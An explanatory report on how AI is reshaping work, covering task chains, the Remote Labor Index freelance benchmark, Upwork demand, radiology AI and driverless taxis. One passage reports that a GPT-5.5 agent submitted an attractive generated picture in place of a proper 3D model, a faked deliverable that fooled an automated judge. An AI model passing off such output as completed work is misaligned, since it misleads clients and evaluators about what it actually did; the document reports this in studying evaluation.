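AI was also more likely to do a task when it did the task immediately before or after. The difference was about 11 percentage points in a simple comparison and 4 to 6 points after Demirer and colleagues adjusted for occupation or activity type. Tasks two places away made no clear difference after these adjustments.

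The theory also implies that two jobs with equally many AI-friendly steps can benefit very differently from AI. In one of the paper's examples, a four-step job alternates between steps that suit AI and steps that don't, and the cheapest arrangement uses no AI. If the same steps are reordered so that the two AI-friendly ones are adjacent, AI does both. The data on business processes fit this prediction, since AI did a smaller share of the work where the AI-friendly steps were more scattered. The data on occupations showed no detectable effect, perhaps because a language model had guessed the order of the steps. These findings are associations, and Demirer and colleagues don't claim that rearranging a job would cause firms to automate more of it.

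### Which other work is easy to check

Chains of steps are worthwhile in programming because a computer can do much of the checking, and a failed attempt does little harm when the agent can restore the previous version. Few occupations have both advantages to the same degree.

Mathematics comes closest to software in how easily work can be tested, now that programs can check each step of a proof. Chip designers can simulate a circuit before it is made. Programs can also reconcile much of bookkeeping against bank statements, although the totals will still match if an expense is under the wrong heading. In these fields, AI that doesn't learn on the job could probably take over long stretches of work, as long as someone looks for the errors that the automatic checks miss.

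Legal drafting is only partly easy to check. Software can confirm that a cited case exists, and a lawyer can read a contract faster than write one, but the contract may not be tested until a dispute years later. Teaching and managing people are harder still, because results are slow and have many causes, and the work can't be rerun. Customer support is difficult because failed attempts happen in front of the customer, though it may be clear within days whether a problem is solved.

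In newer tests where checking the work requires judgement, METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its own researchers could use. Its staff judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The best recent attempts, by Claude Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar", whereas those of a year earlier were clearly below it. Models are improving even at these tasks, but METR has too few of them to say how quickly.

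There is also evidence that AI is improving at work without automatic checks. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations from workers who judged AI's performance on over 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations. Performance was high and rising quickly across a wide range of tasks, with little sign of the sudden surges on particular tasks that METR's results suggest. METR had found similar exponential trends outside software, but from very different starting points. It expects time horizons across all valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

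A worker who can recognise a good answer can check a model's work, as tests do in software, so these results are consistent with AI taking over steps in many office jobs. The time saved depends on whether judging an answer is much quicker than producing it. Firms can sometimes make judging faster by writing down their standards, as programmers do with tests and project notes. This is much harder for Patel's video editor, who could give a model his past edits and a list of his preferences but would still have to watch every clip to decide whether it was good.

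## Freelance projects: whole commissions instead of single tasks

Like Patel with his video clips, most people who buy creative work have no program that can tell them whether a logo suits their company or an animation looks amateurish. A freelance client also pays for the finished product, so an AI system that does nine steps well and spoils the tenth may have produced nothing the client can use. Whole commissions are therefore a hard test for systems with uneven abilities, and the argument that AI needs general competence should be strongest there.

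### How the Remote Labor Index works

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed. Most came from Upwork, a marketplace where clients hire freelancers for short jobs. The researchers, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought samples of past work from 358 freelancers with verified accounts, who had averaged more than 2,300 hours of work through the site. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, advertisements, sound editing, data analysis and small web applications. The average project took a person 29 hours, though half took less than 11.5, and the median price was $200.

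Each project consists of a written brief, the files the professional worked from and the professional's finished work. The AI agent receives the brief and the files and must complete the project without asking questions. Three evaluators compare its result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority of evaluators finds the agent's result at least as good as the professional's.

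The evaluators agreed with one another 94 percent of the time, but two people who each rejected 97 percent of the work at random would agree about as often. The researchers also checked every result marked as a success, which is a better safeguard.

The index by Mazeika and colleagues excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also excludes work that evaluators couldn't inspect in a web browser, such as the hidden parts of a software system. An AI could therefore score 100 percent and still be worse than people at much of what freelancers do.

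### From 2.5 to 15.8 percent

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects, or six out of 240. Those six were worth $1,720 out of a total of about $144,000, so they were cheaper than average. By February 2026 the best score had risen only to 4.2 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. In July the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5.

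Other accounts, including the newsletter Import AI (2026) on 6 July, give Fable 5 a score of 16.1 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the researchers had tested only 218 of the 240 projects when the American government restricted access to the model. The 16.1 percent corresponds to 35 successes, which would be 14.6 percent of all 240 projects if Fable 5 had failed the 22 missing ones. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* also lists 15.8 percent, which corresponds to 38 successes out of 240, so the researchers presumably finished the test once access returned, and Fable 5 passed three more projects. The final figure is therefore 15.8 percent, but the difference hardly matters because the margin of error with 240 projects runs from about 12 to 21 percent.

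Part of the improvement came from better testing conditions. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when they needed one, and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs. The spending limit per project had risen from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had nearly the same conditions as Fable 5, so most of the gap between them and Fable 5 is probably due to the models themselves.

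The researchers also added a second agent as a critic. Without one, an agent tends to be too optimistic about its own work and to stop early. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the result with the brief. The first agent then revises its work, and the two continue until the critic is satisfied or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results and gave the agents a productive way to use a larger budget.

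The July scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so they probably understate what AI can do now.

### What goes wrong

Many of the early failures were crude. In 2025 the evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the AI's results, missing parts in 36 percent, and corrupt or unusable files in 18 percent. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had wanted eight minutes. In other projects a house looked different from one view to the next, or a floor plan didn't match the client's sketch. The successes were mainly in sound editing, logos and advertisements, written reports, and code for interactive charts.

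By July the failures were subtler. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's design was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. Another client wanted a bathroom redesign, including a floor plan and realistic pictures. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a misshapen block with no surface detail.

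The faked picture also shows why AI can't yet replace the human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its pass rate for four earlier agents matched the human evaluators' 3.3 percent. On newer models, it passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3 percent for the human evaluators, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3 percent. To catch the fake, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at the shape from several sides, and today's agents are bad at operating such programs. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can track relative progress.

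The critic agent presumably has the same weakness as the automated judge. It can notice that a file is missing or a video is too short, but it will miss many faults a professional would see at once. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, games and web development, where checking the work requires looking at it and interacting with it.

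The success rate on the Remote Labor Index stays flat or rises slightly as the time a professional needed goes up, whereas in METR's software tests it falls. Current models still fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, but take only minutes to finish some drawing and programming jobs that would take a person hours.

### Tests with higher scores

AI does much better on two other tests of valuable work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, Epoch AI, February 2026) compares them with the Remote Labor Index.

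| Test | Contents | Average human time | Judge | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 real projects, mostly visual or audio | 29 hours | People | 4%, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor | 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, devised by experts | 2 hours | An LLM with a checklist | 30%, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| GDPval, from OpenAI | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, devised by experts | 7 hours | People | 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro |

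In GDPval, an AI completes each task without further contact with whoever set it, and experts compare its work with a professional's. A typical task is to prepare a price quote for a customer of a medical-equipment maker, using a spreadsheet of prices. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74 percent combines the 60 percent of tasks on which the experts preferred its work and the 14 percent they called a tie. In APEX-Agents, an agent might have to determine whether a data breach exposed personal information under European law. It has to find the relevant documents among files from other clients and projects, which is closer to how an office works.

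AI scored 74 percent on GDPval's single tasks and 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index's whole projects. This gap isn't enough to show that AI lacks the general competence needed to hold a project together, because the two benchmarks also cover different kinds of work. GDPval is mostly research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index includes mainly work that people can judge by eye or ear, and AI is weaker with images, sound and 3D models than with text. Brand and Burnham attributed the low project scores partly to this weakness and partly to the length of the projects. The July finding that longer projects aren't harder for AI makes the weakness the better explanation.

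Brand and Burnham also argue that even a perfect score on all three tests wouldn't show that AI could take over a profession. In each test, the AI gets complete instructions at the start and submits its work once. In real work, people find out what the client wants through questions and drafts, handle several projects at once, and have to know their company's policies and plans. Brand and Burnham therefore expect AI that scores highly to change jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time doing the work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

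This argument is strongest for employees. Freelancers usually know little about the client's business beyond the brief, as Brand and Burnham note, so a self-contained test is fairly realistic for them. If any work can be done without general competence or learning on the job, it is probably freelance work.

### Clients began to hire differently

AI could finish very few whole projects before the summer of 2026, but clients had already changed what they bought. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They ranked types of work by exposure to AI, the share of tasks whose duration an LLM could cut by at least half without loss of quality. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the number of contracts in translation, the most exposed type of work, fell by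 about 7 percent relative to work with no exposure, such as music production. In the last four quarters of the data, the gap was 9.6 percent.

In the exposed types of work, a freelancer's education, experience and past reviews also became worse predictors of how much work they got, while price became a better one. In the last year of the data, demand shifted towards cheaper freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang suggest that clients see less reason to pay for experience because they expect AI to make different people's work more alike.

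The sample includes only people who had a contract in 2022 and still had a public profile in March 2026. It excludes anyone who gave up and closed their account, so the real fall may be larger. The comparison also can't detect a change that affected all types of work equally.

Upwork postings do seem to have fallen generally. 虎嗅's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, cites the data firm Vollna's count of more than 2.2 million postings from 2025. Postings fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, and by 32 percent in writing and 20 percent in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29 percent, compared with 19 percent for the whole market. Upwork's management told investors early that year that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less. Some of the fall could have other causes, such as clients moving to other platforms.

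*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, examined where the demand went. It compared each category's share of ChatGPT conversations in late 2025 with its share of Upwork postings in early 2023, before most clients had tried AI. If people were replacing freelancers with ChatGPT, categories with relatively heavy ChatGPT use should have lost share on Upwork, and the others should have gained it. Of the 63 categories, 43 fit this pattern. Postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall, while the share for video and animation rose by about a third.

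Of the 20 exceptions, 14 lost share despite light ChatGPT use and six gained share despite heavy use. The measure is probably misleading for web development, for example, which lost more share than any other category between early 2025 and early 2026 yet made up only 0.5 percent of ChatGPT conversations. The sample covers consumer ChatGPT accounts, and people who build websites with AI may well use coding agents instead. The study also reports shares of postings, not totals, so a category can gain share while shrinking.

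Chin and colleagues also examined AI-related postings, which ask for AI skills, require AI tools or involve improving something AI has made. Compared with other postings in the same category and month, these offered 52 percent more for fixed-price projects. Hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher, but clients bought 41 percent more hours. Clients seem to be commissioning larger projects, such as an AI-generated video that also needs editing and animation, rather than paying much more per hour. But clients who use AI may have had bigger projects to begin with, so these figures don't show that AI made the projects larger.

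### How AI can cost a freelancer a sale without doing the job

Half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index cost $200 or less, well within the price range where Upwork said AI was hurting demand. At the time, the best agent could complete about one in 25 of the projects. AI must therefore have been reducing demand in some way other than by completing whole projects to a professional standard.

One reason is that clients don't always need professional-quality work. Suppose a shop owner thinks a professionally written product page is worth $150 and a freelancer charges $100, so hiring the freelancer leaves the owner $50 better off. If ChatGPT's draft is worth only $80 to the owner but costs almost nothing, using it instead leaves the owner about $80 better off. The draft would fail the Remote Labor Index because it is worse than the professional's, but the freelancer would still lose the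 sale.

A low average score across all projects is also compatible with large losses in a few categories. AI is best at text, and demand for writing and translation fell. The index contains mostly visual and audio projects, where AI usually fails, and demand for video work held up better than the rest.

Clients can also divide a project. A client who has AI draft a script and choose the images may hire someone only to edit the video, or hire someone cheaper to correct the AI's mistakes. Freelancers can likewise give AI some of the steps in their own work, as in the chains of steps that Demirer and colleagues describe, and the time they save lets them accept more commissions at lower prices. Either way, a person still delivers the project, but the client pays for less human time.

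The size of the change is consistent with partial substitution. Siddiq and Zhang estimate a change of 7 to 10 percent for the most exposed work, which is small next to the share of writing tasks that AI can help with. AI has taken a little of the demand, and people still do most of the work.

### Does a whole project require general competence?

Mazeika and colleagues come close to endorsing the necessity premise. They suggest that an AI able to do all current remote work, and not merely trained for the test, would probably have many of the general cognitive skills that people have. That is plausible, but AI could transform the economy without doing all remote work, so the important question is how much of it a system can do before it has those skills.

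The natural argument that AI can't do much is that every part of a project must be good enough. If a project has five parts and the AI gets each one right 70 percent of the time, it will get all five right only about 17 percent of the time, close to Fable 5's score. On this account, a system must be reliable at everything, which is roughly what general competence means.

But if failures piled up in this way, longer projects should fail more often, because they usually have more parts. They don't, although this may be because long projects just contain more of the same kind of work. The pattern fits better if projects fail because AI lacks a few specific abilities, mainly using professional software and judging by eye or ear whether the result is right. Whether a project needs those abilities would then matter more than its length.

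The same arithmetic also undermines the argument, because it implies that ordinary improvement can have a large effect. If the AI got each of the five parts right 90 percent of the time, it would complete 59 percent of the projects without any new kind of ability.

The speed of improvement is the best evidence here against the necessity premise. The best score rose more than sixfold in nine months, yet the models still didn't learn on the job or have anything like general competence, as the voting questions and the research proposals showed. Better models, more time, better software and a critic were enough to produce this gain. A skeptic could have said that each completed project needed a generally competent professional. The remaining 84 percent may be harder, so improvement could slow, but there was no sign of this by July.

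Some of the remaining failures support the critics on a different capability, grounding in something like the sense they meant. Transcribing a song requires hearing it, and trying out a game requires watching it move and reacting in time. These tasks make a better case for the critics than call centres did, where the model could look up the location of a customer's card in a database. An agent can't look up whether its own animation looks right, but a person can judge that, often within minutes. For now, a client who wants to use AI for such work needs a person to do the watching and listening.

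## Radiology: an automated task inside a job that remains

AI agents are still bad at judging by eye whether an animation or a bathroom design looks right, but narrower software matched specialists on some medical images years ago. CheXNet, a model released in 2017 and trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Reading scans is their central task, and it involves digital images and fairly clear right answers. Radiology shows what can happen to a job after AI learns its main task. It is also a good test of causal reasoning, because the early systems failed in ways Judea Pearl's argument would predict.

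### Hinton's forecast and the following decade

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*

The ten years have passed, and American hospitals are short of radiologists. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. Mousa puts average pay that year at $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in Fortune, puts it at $571,000. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employs 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

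The national workforce has grown much more slowly than that. The American College of Radiology expects 26 percent more radiologists over 30 years, which is less than 1 percent a year. The number of CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled in a decade, according to *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* by the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz (2025). Outpatients waited more than twice as long for an interpretation in 2023 as in 2014, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026).

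Hinton was closer to the truth about the technology. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that by the end of 2025 the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,430 medical devices that use AI, 76 percent of them for radiology. Hinton has since said that he meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Joshua Gans, who was at the conference, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would do the diagnosis from his advice to stop training people. Whether that advice was sound also depends on what else radiologists do, who may sign a report and how many scans doctors order.

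### Classifiers that recognised the hospital

An image classifier learns from scans that experts have labelled with the correct diagnosis, and it will use any feature of the image that correlates with the label. If a hospital's COVID-19 ward has its own X-ray machine, and that machine leaves a faint signature on its images, the classifier can score very well by recognising the machine. It then fails at a hospital where all patients share one machine. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* gives this example and another, in which very sick patients lie down for an X-ray while others stand. The researchers removed several such clues, for instance by cropping the images to the lungs, but the models still used others.

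This is an example of the causal deficit. The illness causes the shadows on the lung, but the machine's signature is correlated with the illness only because of how one hospital arranged its wards. A radiologist knows that moving a patient to another machine doesn't affect whether they have pneumonia, but nothing in the classifier's training teaches it to distinguish the two kinds of clue.

In an early test of the problem, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. They compared neural networks' performance on new images from the hospitals that had supplied the training data with their performance on images from elsewhere. Networks trained at one hospital could do substantially worse at another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts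 over signal* reports that classifiers built during the pandemic lost half of their predictive performance on a second dataset. The researchers had expected images from a single region to contain fewer misleading clues, but models trained on such images failed elsewhere too.

We would expect this from the theorem linking robustness to causal models, because a new hospital is a changed environment. It supports the necessity premise for a single system that must work everywhere without help.

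### How developers make up for it

Developers can train a model on images from many hospitals so that it doesn't learn to predict disease from one machine's signature. But they often test it at too few hospitals. Mousa reports that, among 2024 AI models whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38 percent had been tested at only one hospital, and that accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on other hospitals' data. A careful hospital therefore checks a tool on its own scans before using it.

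Regulators and developers also restrict what a system may attempt. IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage caused by diabetes, is one of the few systems that American clinics may use without a doctor reading the image. It accepts only adults who have not already been diagnosed with this damage, and it needs two photographs of a specified part of the eye at a minimum resolution. If glare or poor focus spoils a photograph, the software must stop and refer the patient to a specialist. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, manufacturers often seek American clearance for only a narrow range of uses. The petition asked the FDA to exempt some radiology software from review before sale, but the agency rejected the petition's arguments in April 2026, AuntMinnie reports.

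With these measures, people do the causal reasoning. An engineer works out which differences between hospitals could mislead the system, and the restrictions keep it from being used on cases where those differences would mislead it. This work has to be repeated at every site.

The newest systems still need this help. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools a decade of studies and reports an average accuracy of 0.89, measured by AUC, the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen image with cancer higher than one without. Guessing would score 0.5. In a new setting, the result could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96, and more recent studies don't vary any less. Results varied much less within Norway's programme, where four different systems scored between 0.921 and 0.928, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence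 model for screen-reading*. This suggests that accuracy may have reached a ceiling there. Accuracy may therefore depend more on where a hospital is than on which of the leading products it buys.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on AI in routine reading comes from a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University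 explains.

| Result | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared after a clear screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures are from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also gives the reduction in reading work as 44 percent, equivalent to about 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of two.

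Gommers and colleagues designed the trial mainly to check that using AI didn't raise the rate of cancers appearing after a clear screening by 20 percent or more. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI. The confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, which rules out a 20 percent rise but doesn't establish a fall. The share of cancers caught also improved with AI, and that improvement was statistically significant.

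The trial covered one country and one AI system, and a radiologist still looked at every image. But its results were better than those of earlier software. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began paying extra for computer-aided mammograms in 2001. A later study of 43 clinics found that those using the software performed 20 percent more biopsies but detected no more cancer.

Radiologists could also rely on the software too much. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, specialists who saw the computer's prompts found barely half the cancers, while others who read the same films without prompts found 68 percent. The gap was largest where the software had missed the cancer. Kay Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to recognise the machine's mistakes.

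The Swedish savings came from dropping a second reading, which most American screening doesn't have. If one radiologist reads each scan whether or not AI is used, detection software can add work. Langlotz says radiologists have to track down everything it flags and decide which findings are real, according to Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026).

### Reading without a doctor

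Larger savings require software that reports some images without a radiologist. In 2022 the European Union allowed a product called ChestLink to do this for chest X-rays, according to The Verge's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained a European certificate for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist reads every mammogram that the software doesn't classify as clearly normal, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. About 97 percent of screening mammograms are normal, so the potential saving is large.

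Vara says that accuracy was not the main obstacle. The company had to handle shifts in performance across scanners, clinics and populations, and meet the EU's requirement for human oversight. It monitors each site and returns it to full human reading if detection rates or other signals move outside set limits. Vara has an interest in praising its own algorithm, but its account fits the history of the field. The performance shifts that Zech and colleagues studied still occur, but monitoring now limits the damage without the classifier needing any causal understanding. Screening programmes have not yet adopted the autonomous mode, and Vara expects adoption to take years.

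### What else radiologists do

The work radiologists do besides reading scans is only part of the reason their jobs remain, although a common explanation is that reading takes up little of their time. Mousa cites a 2012 study at three hospitals in which direct interpretation took 36 percent of radiologists' time. Langlotz averaged two studies, one of them apparently the same one, and got 66.7 percent, but his category also includes performing procedures. Talking to patients took only 0.2 percent. These studies lean towards teaching hospitals, and many radiologists now work from home and do little besides read scans.

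The obstacles also differ from one duty to another. Some duties have several, so the table gives the most important.

| Duty | Main reason a person still does it |
|---|---|
| Clearing plainly normal mammograms and chest X-rays | Law, liability and payment |
| Interpreting rare or ambiguous scans | Missing capabilities: causal reasoning and general competence |
| Advising other doctors on a difficult case | Missing capabilities, and doctors' wish to question a colleague |
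| Carrying out procedures guided by live images | Physical skill |
| Choosing how to scan each patient | Integration: software could already do this for 69 percent of scans with 95 percent accuracy |
| Finding the patient's history and passing on urgent results | Integration with hospital records and messaging |
| Drafting the report | Integration, and the time it takes to check a draft |
| Signing the report | Law and liability |

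Liability is a strong barrier. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers fear that one faulty algorithm could harm many patients at once. Mousa quotes standard contract language that covers only interpretations a licensed physician has reviewed. The maker of IDx-DR addresses this by promising to compensate clinics that use the product exactly as labeled. In the United States, developers also need new approval after retraining a model, which makes it slower to fix the weaknesses that worry regulators.

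Payment rules can speed or slow adoption. Medicare's extra $7 per mammogram helped spread the old detection software to 74 percent of American mammograms by 2010, and Medicare withdrew the payment in 2018. Hospitals today would need exceptions to billing rules before software could read scans alone, and a product that saves no paid hours is hard to justify. But the founder of Qure.ai, whose software more than 2,100 American hospitals use, told Issue Number One (2026) that the company sells earlier diagnosis more than reduced workload.

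Langlotz estimated how much less radiologists would need to work if hospitals overcame these barriers. He took 15 uses of AI and estimated the effect of each on every task, using published evidence where it existed and his own judgement elsewhere. He estimated that together they would cut radiologists' hours by 33 percent within five years, with a range of 14 to 49 percent. Most of the saving comes from software that drafts reports, which he assumes cuts reading time by 20 percent, and from software that clears half of mammograms and 40 percent of X-rays without a radiologist. The detection tools already in use save almost no time.

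He expects growth in scanning to more than offset this. If the number of scans doubled every ten years, it would rise about 41 percent in five. With a third fewer hours per scan, total hours would fall by about 5 percent, so his central estimate implies that the two effects roughly cancel. But he regards his estimate as the upper end, because some hospitals won't adopt every tool.

### When tasks multiply

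Michael Kremer's O-ring theory (1993) can explain why automating part of a job makes the rest more valuable. He proposed that in much work, the qualities of the separate tasks multiply instead of adding up. He named the theory after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies it to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time between tasks, some of which a machine can take over.

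Suppose a radiologist has two tasks, reading scans and advising other doctors. The quality of each equals the share of time the radiologist spends on it, and output is the two qualities multiplied together. The best split is half and half, so output is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine then reads scans at a quality of 0.9, the radiologist can spend all day advising, and output is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the radiologist still spent only half the day advising, output would be 0.45. Advising also becomes more valuable, because an extra 0.1 of quality there now adds 0.09 to output instead of 0.05.

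The machine doesn't even have to be as good as the person it replaces. In this example any quality above 0.25 raises output, although the radiologist had managed 0.5. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, calls this the focus effect. With n equal tasks, of which machines take over k, output rises if the machines' quality exceeds the worker's earlier quality multiplied by

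((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

With ten tasks and one machine, that factor is about 0.39. The formula is too generous for medicine, though, because it assumes that excellent advice can make up for a badly read scan, which isn't true if the reader missed a tumour.

When output per worker rises, employment holds up only if people want much more of the service. In the example, each radiologist produces 3.6 times as much as before, so if demand stayed the same, hospitals would need only 28 percent as many. Demand grew enough when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT within a year. Faster results gave doctors new reasons to order scans, so Americans' use of imaging rose 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, and no radiologists lost their jobs.

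The same arithmetic shows why high pay is a poor sign that a job is safe from automation. While no machine can advise doctors, output is 0.9 with the radiologist and zero without one. Once a second machine can advise at a quality of 0.9, the two machines produce 0.81 without the radiologist, who then adds only 0.09. Imas argues that firms have the strongest incentive to automate the last remaining task, because they save the whole wage only when that task is automated. A worker's value can therefore rise through years of partial automation and fall abruptly when the last task is automated.

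People also don't necessarily keep the tasks they do best, because AI can take over a chain of steps of the kind Demirer and colleagues describe, including a step that people do better. In radiology, software would find abnormalities, interpret them and write the report, and a doctor would check only the result. The evidence so far is a productivity gain of about 15 percent for X-rays, so checking a draft report seems to take most of the time that reading the scan did.

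Some of a radiologist's work may not divide into tasks at all. Narayanan, in a passage that Willison quotes, says he knows of no task at which radiologists beat AI, and wonders whether jobs are bundles of tasks. He suspects that most people couldn't split their own job into tasks such that automating each one would automate the whole job. His claim about radiologists' tasks is probably too strong, given the wide variation between hospitals, but work that doesn't divide into tasks would explain why so many successful tools have replaced so few hours.

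### What holds radiology back

Radiology gives the necessity premise some support. A system that must read any scan at any hospital without supervision probably needs something close to causal knowledge of how diseases and scanners produce images. This knowledge matters most for rare and ambiguous scans, which are a large part of why hospitals keep radiologists.

However, the premise doesn't explain why AI has saved so little work on ordinary scans. The software in the Swedish trial cut reading by 44 percent by ranking images, and there was no sign that it needed the missing ability. Two European products are already allowed to clear normal images alone, within limits that compensate for their weaknesses. Even if a classifier had perfect causal reasoning, American hospitals would still need insurers to cover it, regulators to approve it and rules for paying for its readings. The FDA sets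 a high bar for autonomous software because a hidden defect could harm thousands of people, so these barriers are partly about ability. Better systems would get permission more easily, but not automatically.

Cost may also keep people involved. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, find that going from good to near-perfect accuracy is disproportionately expensive, so the cheapest arrangement often has AI do part of a task and a person do the rest. They estimate that individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for only about 11 percent of the pay for tasks computer vision could do. That figure rises sharply if many firms share one system, which favours work that looks the same everywhere, and Zech's results are a reason to doubt that radiology does.

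Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine and takes their continued employment as evidence that AI will not displace people in other jobs. That inference is weak for jobs with different protections. Translators on Upwork, for example, need no licence, and their clients can accept a rough draft without asking an insurer. Demand for their work fell soon after ChatGPT appeared.

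## Driverless taxis: physical work in a restricted environment

Taxi driving has some of the protections that keep radiologists employed, since an operator needs a permit and is liable when its car hits somebody. But the car also has to act in the physical world, where it can't undo a mistake. If any kind of work requires AI to have a general world model, driving is a good candidate, because streets contain people who do unexpected things and objects that no training data includes.

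Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its taxis make more than half a million trips a week (Popa 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*), though the system that drives them can't do any other job.

### How a Waymo car drives

Each car carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Before opening a service, Waymo maps the streets in detail, including lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. The car compares its lidar readings with this map to locate itself far more precisely than satellite navigation can.

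The software then identifies and tracks whatever the map doesn't contain, such as a cyclist or a parked van. Waymo trained neural networks on recorded driving to forecast several possible paths for each road user, with a probability for each. In a dataset that Waymo released for research on this step, the task is to forecast eight seconds ahead. Finally, a planner compares the car's possible manoeuvres against those forecasts and chooses one. If a cyclist is about to reach a parked van, for example, the forecasts will include a swerve into the car's lane, so the planner slows the car or leaves more room. The cycle repeats several times a second.

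This is a world model in the sense used here, because it predicts how a scene will change, including in response to the car. But it covers only streets, and only a few seconds at a time. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the American road-safety regulator, the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and kept driving. Recognising water is much easier than predicting what it will do to a car, though plenty of human drivers make the same mistake.

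### A general model in the simulator

Waymo also tests its software over billions of simulated miles. Most developers train their simulators only on recordings from their own cars, which contain few rare events. The Waymo World Model, a simulator that Waymo (2026) introduced in February, instead builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images.

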